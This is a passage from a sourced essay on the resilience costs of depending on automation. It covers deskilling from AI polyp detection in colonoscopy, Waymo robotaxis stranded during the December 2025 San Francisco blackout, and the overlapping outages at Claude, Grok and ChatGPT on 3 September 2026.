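A Japanese centre installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years, an arrangement closer to the Polish one. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 matched examinations, half of them with AI. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% continued to improve even in examinations without AI, and those who started lower stayed level. This is the most direct challenge to the Polish result, though doctors could have improved for other reasons over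 three years. A favourable editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the research team included developers of the software.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, found the Japanese data less comforting. The doctors had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, and Henry and East suspect that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's group answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that the patients probably differed in ways nobody had measured. The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so the software was unlikely to affect whether doctors found them.

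### What AI adds while it is running

Randomised trials mostly show that AI improves detection while it is on. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* describes a pooled analysis of 28 trials with 23,861 patients, in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by a relative 20% and cut the adenoma miss rate by 55%. Most of the extra adenomas were very small. The benefit is less certain where doctors already have high detection rates. A trial reported in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* found no significant overall gain in the detection rate. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancers or deaths.

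Budzyń and colleagues argue that deskilling may have inflated these results. If using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, a trial that compares the same doctors with and without AI overstates what the software adds. In Poland, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% for unaided work in the same months but lower than the 28.4% before AI arrived. The argument holds only if AI caused the fall in unaided detection in Poland, and the Japanese study found no such decline.

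### Skills that people never learn

The Polish doctors had learned to find polyps long before the software arrived. A trainee who starts with AI may never learn to find them alone, and an editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warned that this could go unnoticed until the AI is taken away. That trainee would then need full training from somebody who still has the skill, while an experienced doctor who is out of practice may need only a refresher.

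In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how people learn with AI by giving 52 programmers two tasks that used Trio, a package of ready-made code they didn't know. The programmers had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as possible. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

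The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. A gap this large is unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.010). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could well be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors, which is what a programmer most needs to do when AI-written code fails. The group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

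How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Twelve programmers who relied on it to write or repair their code averaged less than 40%. Another twelve, who asked it for explanations or used it only for questions about concepts, averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers who had no AI. But the programmers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been better to begin with.

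The programmers took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using Trio. More than half of the programmers had at least seven years' experience, so they were learning a new tool rather than a new profession. That makes the experiment an imperfect guide to what happens to a trainee doctor.

Other experiments have found effects in opposite directions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. It also describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. In both cases, people who asked for finished text or solutions did worse afterwards than people who asked for explanations or hints.

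Some of what people learn with AI lasts. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, most of the gain was still there a week later. In endoscopy, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI performed better later, though they studied only six doctors.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

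Research on airline pilots suggests that people can lose some of the skills a job requires while keeping others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan their instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with reasoning tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

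Bainbridge expected manual skill to fade too, and there is some evidence that it does. A 2016 simulator study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that airline pilots with less practice flew less precisely by hand. Searching a bowel wall is probably more like the pilots' reasoning tasks than like handling the controls, since a doctor can steer the camera perfectly and still overlook a polyp. Good camera handling would then be poor evidence that a doctor's ability to find polyps hasn't declined.

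### When one doctor's loss becomes everyone's

If one endoscopist gets worse, a hospital can send patients to another. That doesn't work when every hospital in a region uses the same software and all their doctors lose practice together. Staff turnover can make the problem permanent. If 5% of doctors leave each year and their replacements have trained only with AI, then after ten years 40% of doctors will never have worked without it. After twenty years 64% won't have, including many of the people who train newcomers.

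A single fault could then expose the loss of skill everywhere. Suppose a region performs 1,000 colonoscopies a week and AI did cause the fall in detection in Poland. If the region lost the software for a week, its doctors would find adenomas in 224 patients, instead of the 284 they would have found with their old skills. The other 60 patients would be told they were clear, and many might not have another examination for years. Based on the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy in Poland, the doctors would miss about 110 more adenomas than before, although the change in that average was not statistically significant. The region's activity figures would not reveal the problem, because it would still have examined 1,000 patients.

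The week without AI affects the yearly total less than AI's effect on detection in the other 51 weeks. If AI raises detection by a fifth, as the pooled trials suggest, the doctors find adenomas in about 2,900 more patients over those 51 weeks than if they had never adopted it. If they only match the Polish doctors' detection rate on AI days, they find adenomas in about 1,600 fewer.

The region could also avoid much of the harm by postponing examinations. Only 12% of the Polish patients had alarm symptoms such as bleeding or weight loss, so most examinations could probably wait a week. This works only if the outage is short and the hospitals know that their doctors are worse without AI. The Polish software also ran on a dedicated processor, which might keep working through an internet outage that stops online AI services. A faulty update or a product recall could still stop every machine of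 the same make.

### Scheduled practice without AI

Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on work, and several doctors now propose it for endoscopy. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods with the AI off, in routine work or simulation, and to track performance with and without AI separately. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend AI-off sessions for trainees. Without a schedule, doctors may get little unaided practice. About three quarters of 124 endoscopists surveyed at US veterans' hospitals said they used AI in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

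There is little evidence that regular practice without AI preserves skill. *The enrichment paradox* assumed in its simulation that practice builds skill. The Polish doctors worked without AI in 47% of the study's later examinations, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it. The Japanese doctors also worked with and without AI, and their performance did not decline.

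One reason practice might fail is that a doctor who overlooks a polyp usually never finds out. A hospital could record unaided examinations and run the software on the recordings to show doctors what they missed.

If AI improves detection as much as the pooled trials suggest, practising without it on patients would also mean missing some adenomas. If the region in the example switched the software off for one examination in ten, its doctors would find adenomas in about six fewer patients a week, or 300 a year. Even if the practice fully preserved their skills, it would save only 60 patients from a wrong all-clear in a one-week outage. On these figures, practice on patients is worthwhile only if the region expects to lose the software for about five weeks a year, or if practised doctors also do better with AI switched on. Switching the software off would lead to far fewer missed adenomas among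 experienced doctors like those in Norway, whom AI didn't measurably help. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid this harm altogether, but someone would need to test whether doctors who get better at spotting polyps in recordings also find more of them in patients.

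## San Francisco's robotaxis in the blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, San Francisco's driverless taxis had too few people to back them up, a different problem from the loss of skill that the Polish doctors may have suffered. Fortune (2025) reported that a fire at an electricity substation that Saturday cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark, and taxis run by Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped in junctions and traffic lanes.

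### How a driverless car asks for help

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then cross in turn. Sometimes it first sends a request for a person to confirm that it should go. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the person advises the car on the safest action but doesn't take control of it. The car waits until the advice arrives. On a normal day this causes little disruption, because the answer usually comes quickly and few cars are waiting.

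Three days after the blackout, Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had set up these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), an account of a hearing held by the city's supervisors, reports that by March 2026 the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. That is one operator for every 43 cars, with fewer operators available at any given moment if the 70 work in shifts. The figure should be treated with some caution, because the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2026) wrote of the same hearing that Waymo declined to disclose the ratio.

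### From slow answers to blocked ambulances

Some traffic signals were dark by noon. In its filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service, Waymo (2026) states that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 3 pm it began returning cars to the depot because some of its own facilities had lost power, a small case of common-cause failure. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

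The city's records show problems much earlier. San Francisco's transport agency filed *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) with the same commission, on behalf of the emergency services as well as itself. It describes firefighters arriving at the substation at 2:20 pm to find a Waymo car blocking traffic, which they had to spend time moving so that more crews could get in. Emergency dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline for first responders at around 3 pm. The filing doesn't explain why the car at the substation had stopped, so it doesn't contradict Waymo's account of the dark signals. But it does show there was a warning more than two hours before the surge in requests.

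Two other emergency crews encountered stopped robotaxis just as the remote staff were falling behind. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm encountered one and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 pm the city sent firefighters to a burning building near Grant Avenue and messaged robotaxi companies to keep their cars away. The first unit arrived in four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another unit. A dispatcher who called the hotline about it was still on hold at 5:53 pm.

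By then the mayor, Daniel Lurie, had texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the car on Grant Avenue. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reproduces some of their messages. At 8:24 pm she told him that every location was clear and that her teams had cleared them before 7 pm. But the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service. One likely reason is that cars returning to the depot still had to cross dark junctions.

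### What the two sides counted

| Count for 20 December | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dark signals that Waymo cars crossed | More than 7,000 | Waymo |
| Waymo cars in the outage area, noon to 11 pm | 829 | Waymo |
| Stops of two minutes or more | 1,593 | Waymo |
| Cars that Waymo's crews or tow trucks retrieved | 62 | Waymo, to KQED |
| Reported incidents with driverless cars, 2 pm to midnight | 42, against 6 a week earlier | SFMTA |
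| Dispatchers' calls to Waymo's hotline | 31, lasting 2 h 36 min in total | SFMTA |
| Longest call | 53 minutes, mostly on hold | SFMTA |

The 829 robotaxis made 1,593 long stops, an average of about two each. KQED and the County Transportation Authority both misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

The long stops also include some unrelated to dark signals, such as waits behind another stationary vehicle. Even if all of them had been at dark signals, there would have been about 23 for every 100 dark signals crossed. The true rate is lower, so the software evidently coped with most dark signals.

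The city's count of 42 probably misses many incidents, because staff busy with the emergency had little time to write reports. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked buses or trams, one of which was 41 minutes late. SFMTA admits that it is hard to separate the harm done by stranded robotaxis from that done by the power cut. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved, but the city's records contain at least four incidents in which they moved cars.

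Waymo first claimed that its figures on stops were confidential, then chose to disclose the totals. The public still can't see how long each stop lasted. The totals count a car that waits for two minutes the same as one that blocks a street for an hour, so nobody outside Waymo and its regulator can work out the resilience loss without the durations.

### Why the backlog grew so quickly

A hypothetical example shows how such a queue forms. Suppose 300 cars are driving in a blacked-out area. Each meets 12 dark signals an hour and asks for help at a third of them, so together they make 1,200 requests an hour. If the remote staff can answer 400 requests an hour, the queue grows by 800 an hour, or about 13 a minute.

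They don't fall behind at that rate for long, because a waiting car meets no more signals and makes no more requests. If m cars are still moving, they make 4m requests an hour, while the staff release 400 cars an hour. The number moving therefore changes at a rate of 400 − 4m, which gives

m = 100 + 200e⁻⁴ᵗ, where t is the time in hours.

About 126 cars are waiting after 15 minutes and 196 after an hour, and the number settles at 200. From then on, the average car drives for 15 minutes and then waits 30 minutes for an answer.

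Only 100 of the 300 cars are moving at that point, and the other 200 mainly take up road space, so a fleet of 100 would carry roughly as many passengers.

The staffing in this example could have looked generous the day before the blackout. Suppose that on a normal day each car needs help once every two hours, because of a local problem such as a badly parked lorry. The staff then get about 150 requests an hour. If the requests are independent, the hourly number typically varies by about its square root, 12, and stays between about 125 and 175 in 95% of hours. A manager who looked at a year of such records might well conclude that having enough staff to handle 400 requests an hour is a waste of money.

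The problem gets worse as the fleet grows. A fleet of 3,000 cars would make 1,500 requests an hour on a normal day, and in 95 hours out of 100 the number would be within about 5% of that. A larger fleet therefore seems to need less spare capacity relative to its normal demand. But when a blackout makes every car in the area request help, the extra requests grow in proportion to the number of cars there, and records from normal days don't show how many to expect.

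Sharing staff between cities helps if only a small part of the fleet is in trouble. The 829 cars that drove through the outage area were up to a third of Waymo's fleet, which the Cyprus Mail put at more than 2,500 at the time.

The example exaggerates how often the cars needed to send requests, since the real cars crossed an average of only about eight dark signals each that day. But it also leaves out that stopped cars can block others. Bryant Walker Smith, who writes on the law of automated driving, noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If so, answering requests in the order they arrive could waste answers on cars that have no room to move. He suspected that poor handling of the queue could cause "spiraling delays" beyond those caused by a staff shortage alone. He was speculating before Waymo had explained the backlog, and Waymo has not published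 enough detail to test the idea.

### Fallbacks that were busy too

Emergency crews could call the hotline as a backup when the remote staff fell behind. But the surge in requests from cars that slowed remote assistance also delayed the answering of hotline calls, according to Waymo's explanation as reported by the County Transportation Authority. The hotline received 31 calls over about five hours, a volume that shouldn't have caused delays on its own.

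As a last resort, police officers and firefighters moved the cars themselves. They had little time to spare, since the city's 911 line received 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785, and the fire department had 58% more calls than usual over 24 hours. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reported that Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency management department, told the supervisors that first responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. Waymo answered that first responders had asked for the ability to move its cars and that it didn't want them doing so to become the normal solution.

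The hotline had also failed during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

### What Waymo and the regulators changed

In the invented example, the staff could handle all the requests if the company tripled its staff, had its cars send requests at only one dark signal in nine, or took 200 of the 300 cars off the road. Waymo has done all three to some extent.

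Waymo's main change is a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there can account for the outage and request human confirmation less often. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo and argued that the jams could have cleared if the cars had been free to proceed without the extra check. But the change removes some human checks at junctions where other drivers are behaving less predictably than usual. Waymo's record of 7,000 crossings suggests the cars can handle such junctions, though humans confirmed some of those crossings.

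Waymo also set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. On 20 December, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. In the example, two fifths of the cars are waiting after 15 minutes, so an alert helps only if somebody can act on it within a few minutes. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives also mentioned better staffing during major incidents but couldn't give numbers.

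Smith raises the more basic design question of where a car should wait. A human driver who is unsure would usually pull over. If the cars waited for advice at the kerb, a backlog would delay passengers but leave the street open for ambulances. Smith argues that a system that simply pauses in an active lane may belong in a lower category of automation than robotaxi companies claim.

Two state regulators, the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission, looked into the blackout. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address. Because San Francisco has little power over robotaxis itself, it asked the commission to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, joint exercises with public agencies, and disclosure of the number, length and location of stops.

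A 2024 state law required companies to provide, by 1 July 2026, a phone line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. Such a line would have spared a dispatcher most of a 53-minute call, but the person who answers may still have no crew to send. From 2028, California will also fine robotaxi companies when their cars obstruct emergency vehicles, according to TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026).

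### The floods of 2026

Dark signals are not the only thing that can stop many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). Flooding has been a more persistent problem. In April, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and was swept into a creek. Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles and added software limits for heavy rain, but in May it paused service in six southern cities after cars got into trouble on flooded streets in Atlanta, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

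On 18 November a storm dropped 2.31 inches of rain on central San Francisco, not far short of the average for the whole month. Waymo had watched the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but the mayor said at least five got stuck in flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger sat in a stopped car for half an hour before remote staff moved it into the right-hand lane. The company suspended service at about 11 am, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, and resumed the next morning.

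Five days later, with another storm and unusually high tides on the way, Waymo stopped all service in the Bay Area at 4 am on Monday 23 November. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that "operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads". Waymo gave no date for its return and said it would resume service gradually as the weather improved.

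### Whether early withdrawal counts as resilience

When Waymo withdraws its service, its own passengers lose 100 percent of it, or 2,400 percent-hours for each full day, whether or not a street floods. Forecasts are also often wrong. World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務* reports that the expected rain and wind had already weakened by the time service stopped on 23 November, although the city still feared flooding from the tides.

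Withdrawing later might not have preserved much service, however. On 18 November the company stayed on the road until cars were stuck, and its passengers still lost service for most of a day. The city had also asked people to avoid unnecessary travel during the later storm, so fewer of them needed a taxi. Early withdrawal looks like the better choice for keeping ambulances and buses moving, provided that people who must travel have another way to do it. In a blackout, running a smaller fleet might be even better, since the invented example suggests that part of the fleet can carry nearly as many passengers as all of it. A smaller fleet would not help much on a street that no car can get through.

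San Francisco still has buses, private cars and human taxi drivers, so it can do without Waymo for a few days. That would be harder if robotaxis had put most of the human drivers out of business. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency planning that accounts for mass dependence on automated vehicles. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Hector Castellanos, who drives for Uber and Lyft, proposes limiting self-driving cars to 5% of California's ride-hailing vehicles. He has an obvious interest in such a limit, but it would also keep human drivers available as a fallback.

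The strongest reason against a tight limit is the number of people human drivers injure. Waymo calculates that over 270 million miles up to June 2026, its cars had 841 fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. If 800 cars each drove 150 miles a day, handing their trips to human drivers would, at that rate, cause about one extra injury crash every two to three days. A week's suspension for a storm that never arrives would therefore mean missed trips and, unless people stayed at home, more injuries.

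This is the company's own analysis, and its cars don't drive in some of the worst weather, which may tilt the comparison slightly in their favor. Still, such a bias is unlikely to explain most of an 82% reduction. The record covers only crashes, so if a patient had died because a robotaxi held up the ambulance, the death would not appear in it.

Withdrawing the cars early also requires a forecast. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, called the blackout "just a shot across the bow" compared with an earthquake, which would come without warning and could bring down the phone networks the cars use to request help. Hundreds of cars might then have to move off evacuation routes without human advice. At the hearing in March, the city's emergency and fire departments asked Waymo to connect their "avoid the area" messages directly to its software, but Waymo's representative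 said he couldn't commit to that.

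## The simultaneous AI outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, AI services from three competing companies failed within 80 minutes. The first reported problems were with Anthropic's Claude, followed by Grok, made by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and then OpenAI's ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. For part of the morning, a business that used one of these services as a backup for another had trouble with both. In San Francisco, by contrast, the cars that stopped all belonged to one company, so passengers could still call a human driver.

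### What failed and when

All times below are Pacific and come from the companies' status pages and statements. Monitoring sites keep copies of many status updates. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) has Anthropic's, its *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) has OpenAI's, and Pingoru (2026) has those of Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several companies.

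| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 am | 9:16 am | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 am | 10:05 am | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| Cursor | 7:17 am | 9:31 am | "An upstream Anthropic issue" |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 am | 9:55 am | A routing error, fixed at about 8:17 am |

Claude's failure was partial. Anthropic reported more errors than usual in seven of its models, five of which had recovered by 8:25 am. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not on Anthropic's list, seemed to have only brief trouble shortly after 9 am, according to WIRED.

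OpenAI said it had fixed the routing error by about 8:17 am, but Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) notes that OpenAI's status page also recorded a second period of errors. That entry stayed open until 9:55 am, and OpenAI has not said what caused the later errors.

Ticong (2026) calculated in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that all three companies' services were in trouble at once for 93 minutes. This matches the time from ChatGPT's first errors to Claude's recovery. The overlap was only 34 minutes if ChatGPT's trouble is counted as ending with the 8:17 fix. OpenAI's statements mention ChatGPT and Codex but not its API, through which other firms' software uses its models, so that software may have kept working.

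Cursor failed because its suppliers did. Users who asked for a Claude model saw errors in Cursor's editor, command-line tool and cloud agents. Schoon reported in *It’s not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down* that Cursor also blamed the Grok outage. Cursor posted its first notice 54 minutes after Anthropic's trouble began, and could do little except pass on Anthropic's updates. When Anthropic posted that most Claude models had recovered, the news took half an hour to appear on Cursor's status page.

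### What is known about the causes

SpaceXAI gave the most specific explanation. It blamed an outage in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). The company did not name these partners or explain what caused the outage.

Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI in Memphis. In May 2026 it agreed to use all of Colossus 1, a data centre there, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the rent is $1.25 billion a month and that SpaceX had struggled to connect the site to its other data centres. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of a larger data centre in the same city. If Anthropic has all of Colossus 1, the fault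 that stopped Grok was probably at Colossus 2 or in something the two sites share, such as a power supply or network link. A fault in either place could also have affected Claude.

A fault in Memphis is therefore the most natural explanation for Claude and Grok failing seven minutes apart, but neither company has confirmed it. Anthropic named no outside provider, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, and declined to comment to WIRED. Most Claude models recovered at least 100 minutes before Grok. Anthropic may have moved their work elsewhere; ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that it also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Two unrelated faults could also have produced the same pattern.

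Nothing published so far connects ChatGPT to Memphis. Schoon suggested during the outage that Microsoft's cloud, Azure, might be the common factor, but ITPro found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had reported no cloud downtime that day, and that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said its services were normal. CircleID points out that the companies could still share something that public status pages don't cover.

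ITPro also reported another theory from some users on X, that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. This fits the order of events, since ChatGPT failed last, but OpenAI did not mention extra demand, and a routing error can overload machines without it. In an earlier outage of about 40 minutes, OpenAI found that a configuration change had sent far too much traffic to a small part of its capacity. A surge of new users could have made a similar mistake worse on 3 September, but only OpenAI has the traffic records to show whether there was a surge.

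A day later, none of the three companies had published a detailed root-cause report, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. None seems to have published one since.

### The layers beneath an AI service

A failed request looks much the same to a user wherever the fault is. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) lists several places where it might be, including the application, the login service, the system that coordinates the models, the routing of traffic and the cloud provider's infrastructure. Other outages at OpenAI and Anthropic have involved several of these layers:

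- **Login:** OpenAI once installed a configuration update that didn't match the version of an internal service it was running. The service could no longer fetch users' data, which disrupted logins and conversations, OpenAI reported.
- **Model capacity:** On 4 March 2026, an OpenAI scheduling system carried out a large batch of queued actions all at once. This reduced the capacity available to run models for about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI (2026).
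- **Outside infrastructure:** In October 2025, an error at one of Anthropic's suppliers exposed a weakness in Anthropic's own systems, which also slowed the recovery. Anthropic's *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service* puts the disruption at two and a half hours.

Two products with different names can share any of these layers. A firm that writes code with Cursor and answers customers with Claude has two suppliers, but a fault at Anthropic can disrupt both. A firm that uses two competing models, Claude and Grok, may still have both running in one city. *xAI's Colossus Cluster* (measuredai, 2026) describes further computing deals that SpaceX has made with Google and an open-source AI developer. As more AI companies rent from the same owner, buying from several of them protects a customer less than the number of brands suggests.

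What suppliers share can also change without the customer doing anything. In the common-cause formula, b for Claude and Grok probably rose in May 2026, when Anthropic took over Colossus 1. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that businesses cannot judge the risk of a repeat when suppliers don't explain overlapping failures. He wants firms to map their dependencies down to the underlying infrastructure, which they can do only if their suppliers disclose it.

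### How Amazon's automation deleted an address

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, published a much fuller explanation of its outage of 20 October 2025. The outage began in Northern Virginia with DynamoDB, a database that many other services depend on. Software finds DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines the software can contact. According to Amazon, DynamoDB needs hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, so the company had automated their upkeep.

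One program, the Planner, drew up plans that listed which addresses to use. Another, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. Amazon ran three independent copies of the Enactor in separate locations so that updates would continue if one copy failed. The copies came into conflict as follows:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, and then ran into unusually long delays while applying it.
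2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor, which had finished its updates, deleted plans much older than its own. These included the plan that the slow Enactor had just put into effect.
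5. The deletion left the address record empty, so software could no longer look up where to find DynamoDB. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying another plan.

Amazon had added the spare copies for resilience, but they made this conflict possible. If there had been only one Enactor, no other copy could have overwritten its work or deleted its plan. All three copies also stopped working at the same time once the shared records were inconsistent.

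Engineers had to restore the address by hand, and DynamoDB was back after just under three hours. But the system that manages Amazon's rented servers had lost contact with many of them while the database was down. It tried to reconnect to them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out before they finished, which created more work. Amazon had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, which let the system catch up. Newly launched servers did not work normally again until about 14 hours after the outage began.

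Amazon then switched off the Planner and the Enactor worldwide while it fixed the flaw. It could hardly manage so many records without such automation permanently. As Bainbridge would have expected, the automation handled the routine work and left people to deal with a failure that its designers hadn't foreseen.

### How automatic protection prolonged an OpenAI outage

OpenAI's outage of 23 July 2026 took a similar course. OpenAI (2026) reports that a supplier's maintenance system extended routine work to network devices it should have left alone. The work removed routes that carried traffic into and out of one region. OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic elsewhere after about an hour, and services started to recover after three and a half hours, as the supplier reversed the change.

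The supplier's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a service with traffic, then began to drop traffic in other regions. Engineers had to get the supplier to lift it. The whole disruption lasted nearly seven hours. OpenAI does not say what set off the protection, but returning traffic may have done so. If so, the outage resembles the fictional cascade of 2028 described earlier, in which cloud companies' agents mistake a rush of legitimate requests for an attack.

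OpenAI's planned improvements include automated recommendations for shifting traffic, more regions that can take over from one another, and more rehearsals of regional failures. The rehearsals matter because the other two measures add mechanisms that could themselves go wrong during an emergency.

### Suppliers that withdraw by choice

A supplier can also cut off a customer when nothing is broken. On 16 June 2026, SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares, according to measuredai. On 28 August, less than a week before the outages, OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, proposing 12 November as the date.

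Eleven weeks' notice is enough time for Cursor to test other models and move users to them, which an outage does not allow. However, Cursor cannot wait for the service to return, and losing OpenAI's models would also make its suppliers less varied. Epoch AI lists Anthropic and SpaceXAI, but not OpenAI, as users of Colossus 2, so Cursor would depend more on that data center in Memphis.

Anthropic is exposed to a similar decision. After the lease of Colossus 1, Musk wrote "We reserve the right to reclaim the compute", with a condition about the tenant's AI. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the post. According to measuredai, Google and SpaceX can each leave their own deal on 90 days' notice from the end of 2026. A dispute between two such companies could therefore reduce service for customers who have no contract with the data centre's owner and no say in the dispute.

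Willison also quotes someone who vowed never to depend on xAI's products again. The complaint was about Grok 4.1 Fast, a model that a project called SpeechMap had selected in March. A customer who chose a model after careful testing has to repeat the tests when the supplier replaces it, even if the replacement is better.

### Ookla's count of disruption days

Ookla, a company that analyses internet services, counted disruption days for AI services using 471 days of US data from Downdetector, a website where people report problems. The data ran up to 16 April 2026. A service had a disruption day when it received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) gives combined totals for ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft Copilot of six in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first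 quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

These figures count users' reports, not downtime, and the method probably exaggerates Claude's problems. Claude received almost no reports until mid-July 2025, when use began to grow. Those quiet months make up about two fifths of the period, so they pull the median down to roughly the level of a quiet day after July. As the number of users grew, a fault of the same size produced more reports, so more days passed the threshold even if Claude was no less reliable.

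ChatGPT has the opposite problem because its median was already high. Its reports rarely rise tenfold, even though it had four of the five largest days in the AI data. But growth in use cannot easily explain everything. The other three services had 12 disruption days in the first quarter of 2026, at least twice as many as a year earlier.

The number of user reports also depends heavily on which site collects them. On 3 September, Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, the most for that service in over a year, according to International Business Times. Pulsetic recorded a peak of 11 reports an hour for ChatGPT and Codex and 185 for Claude.

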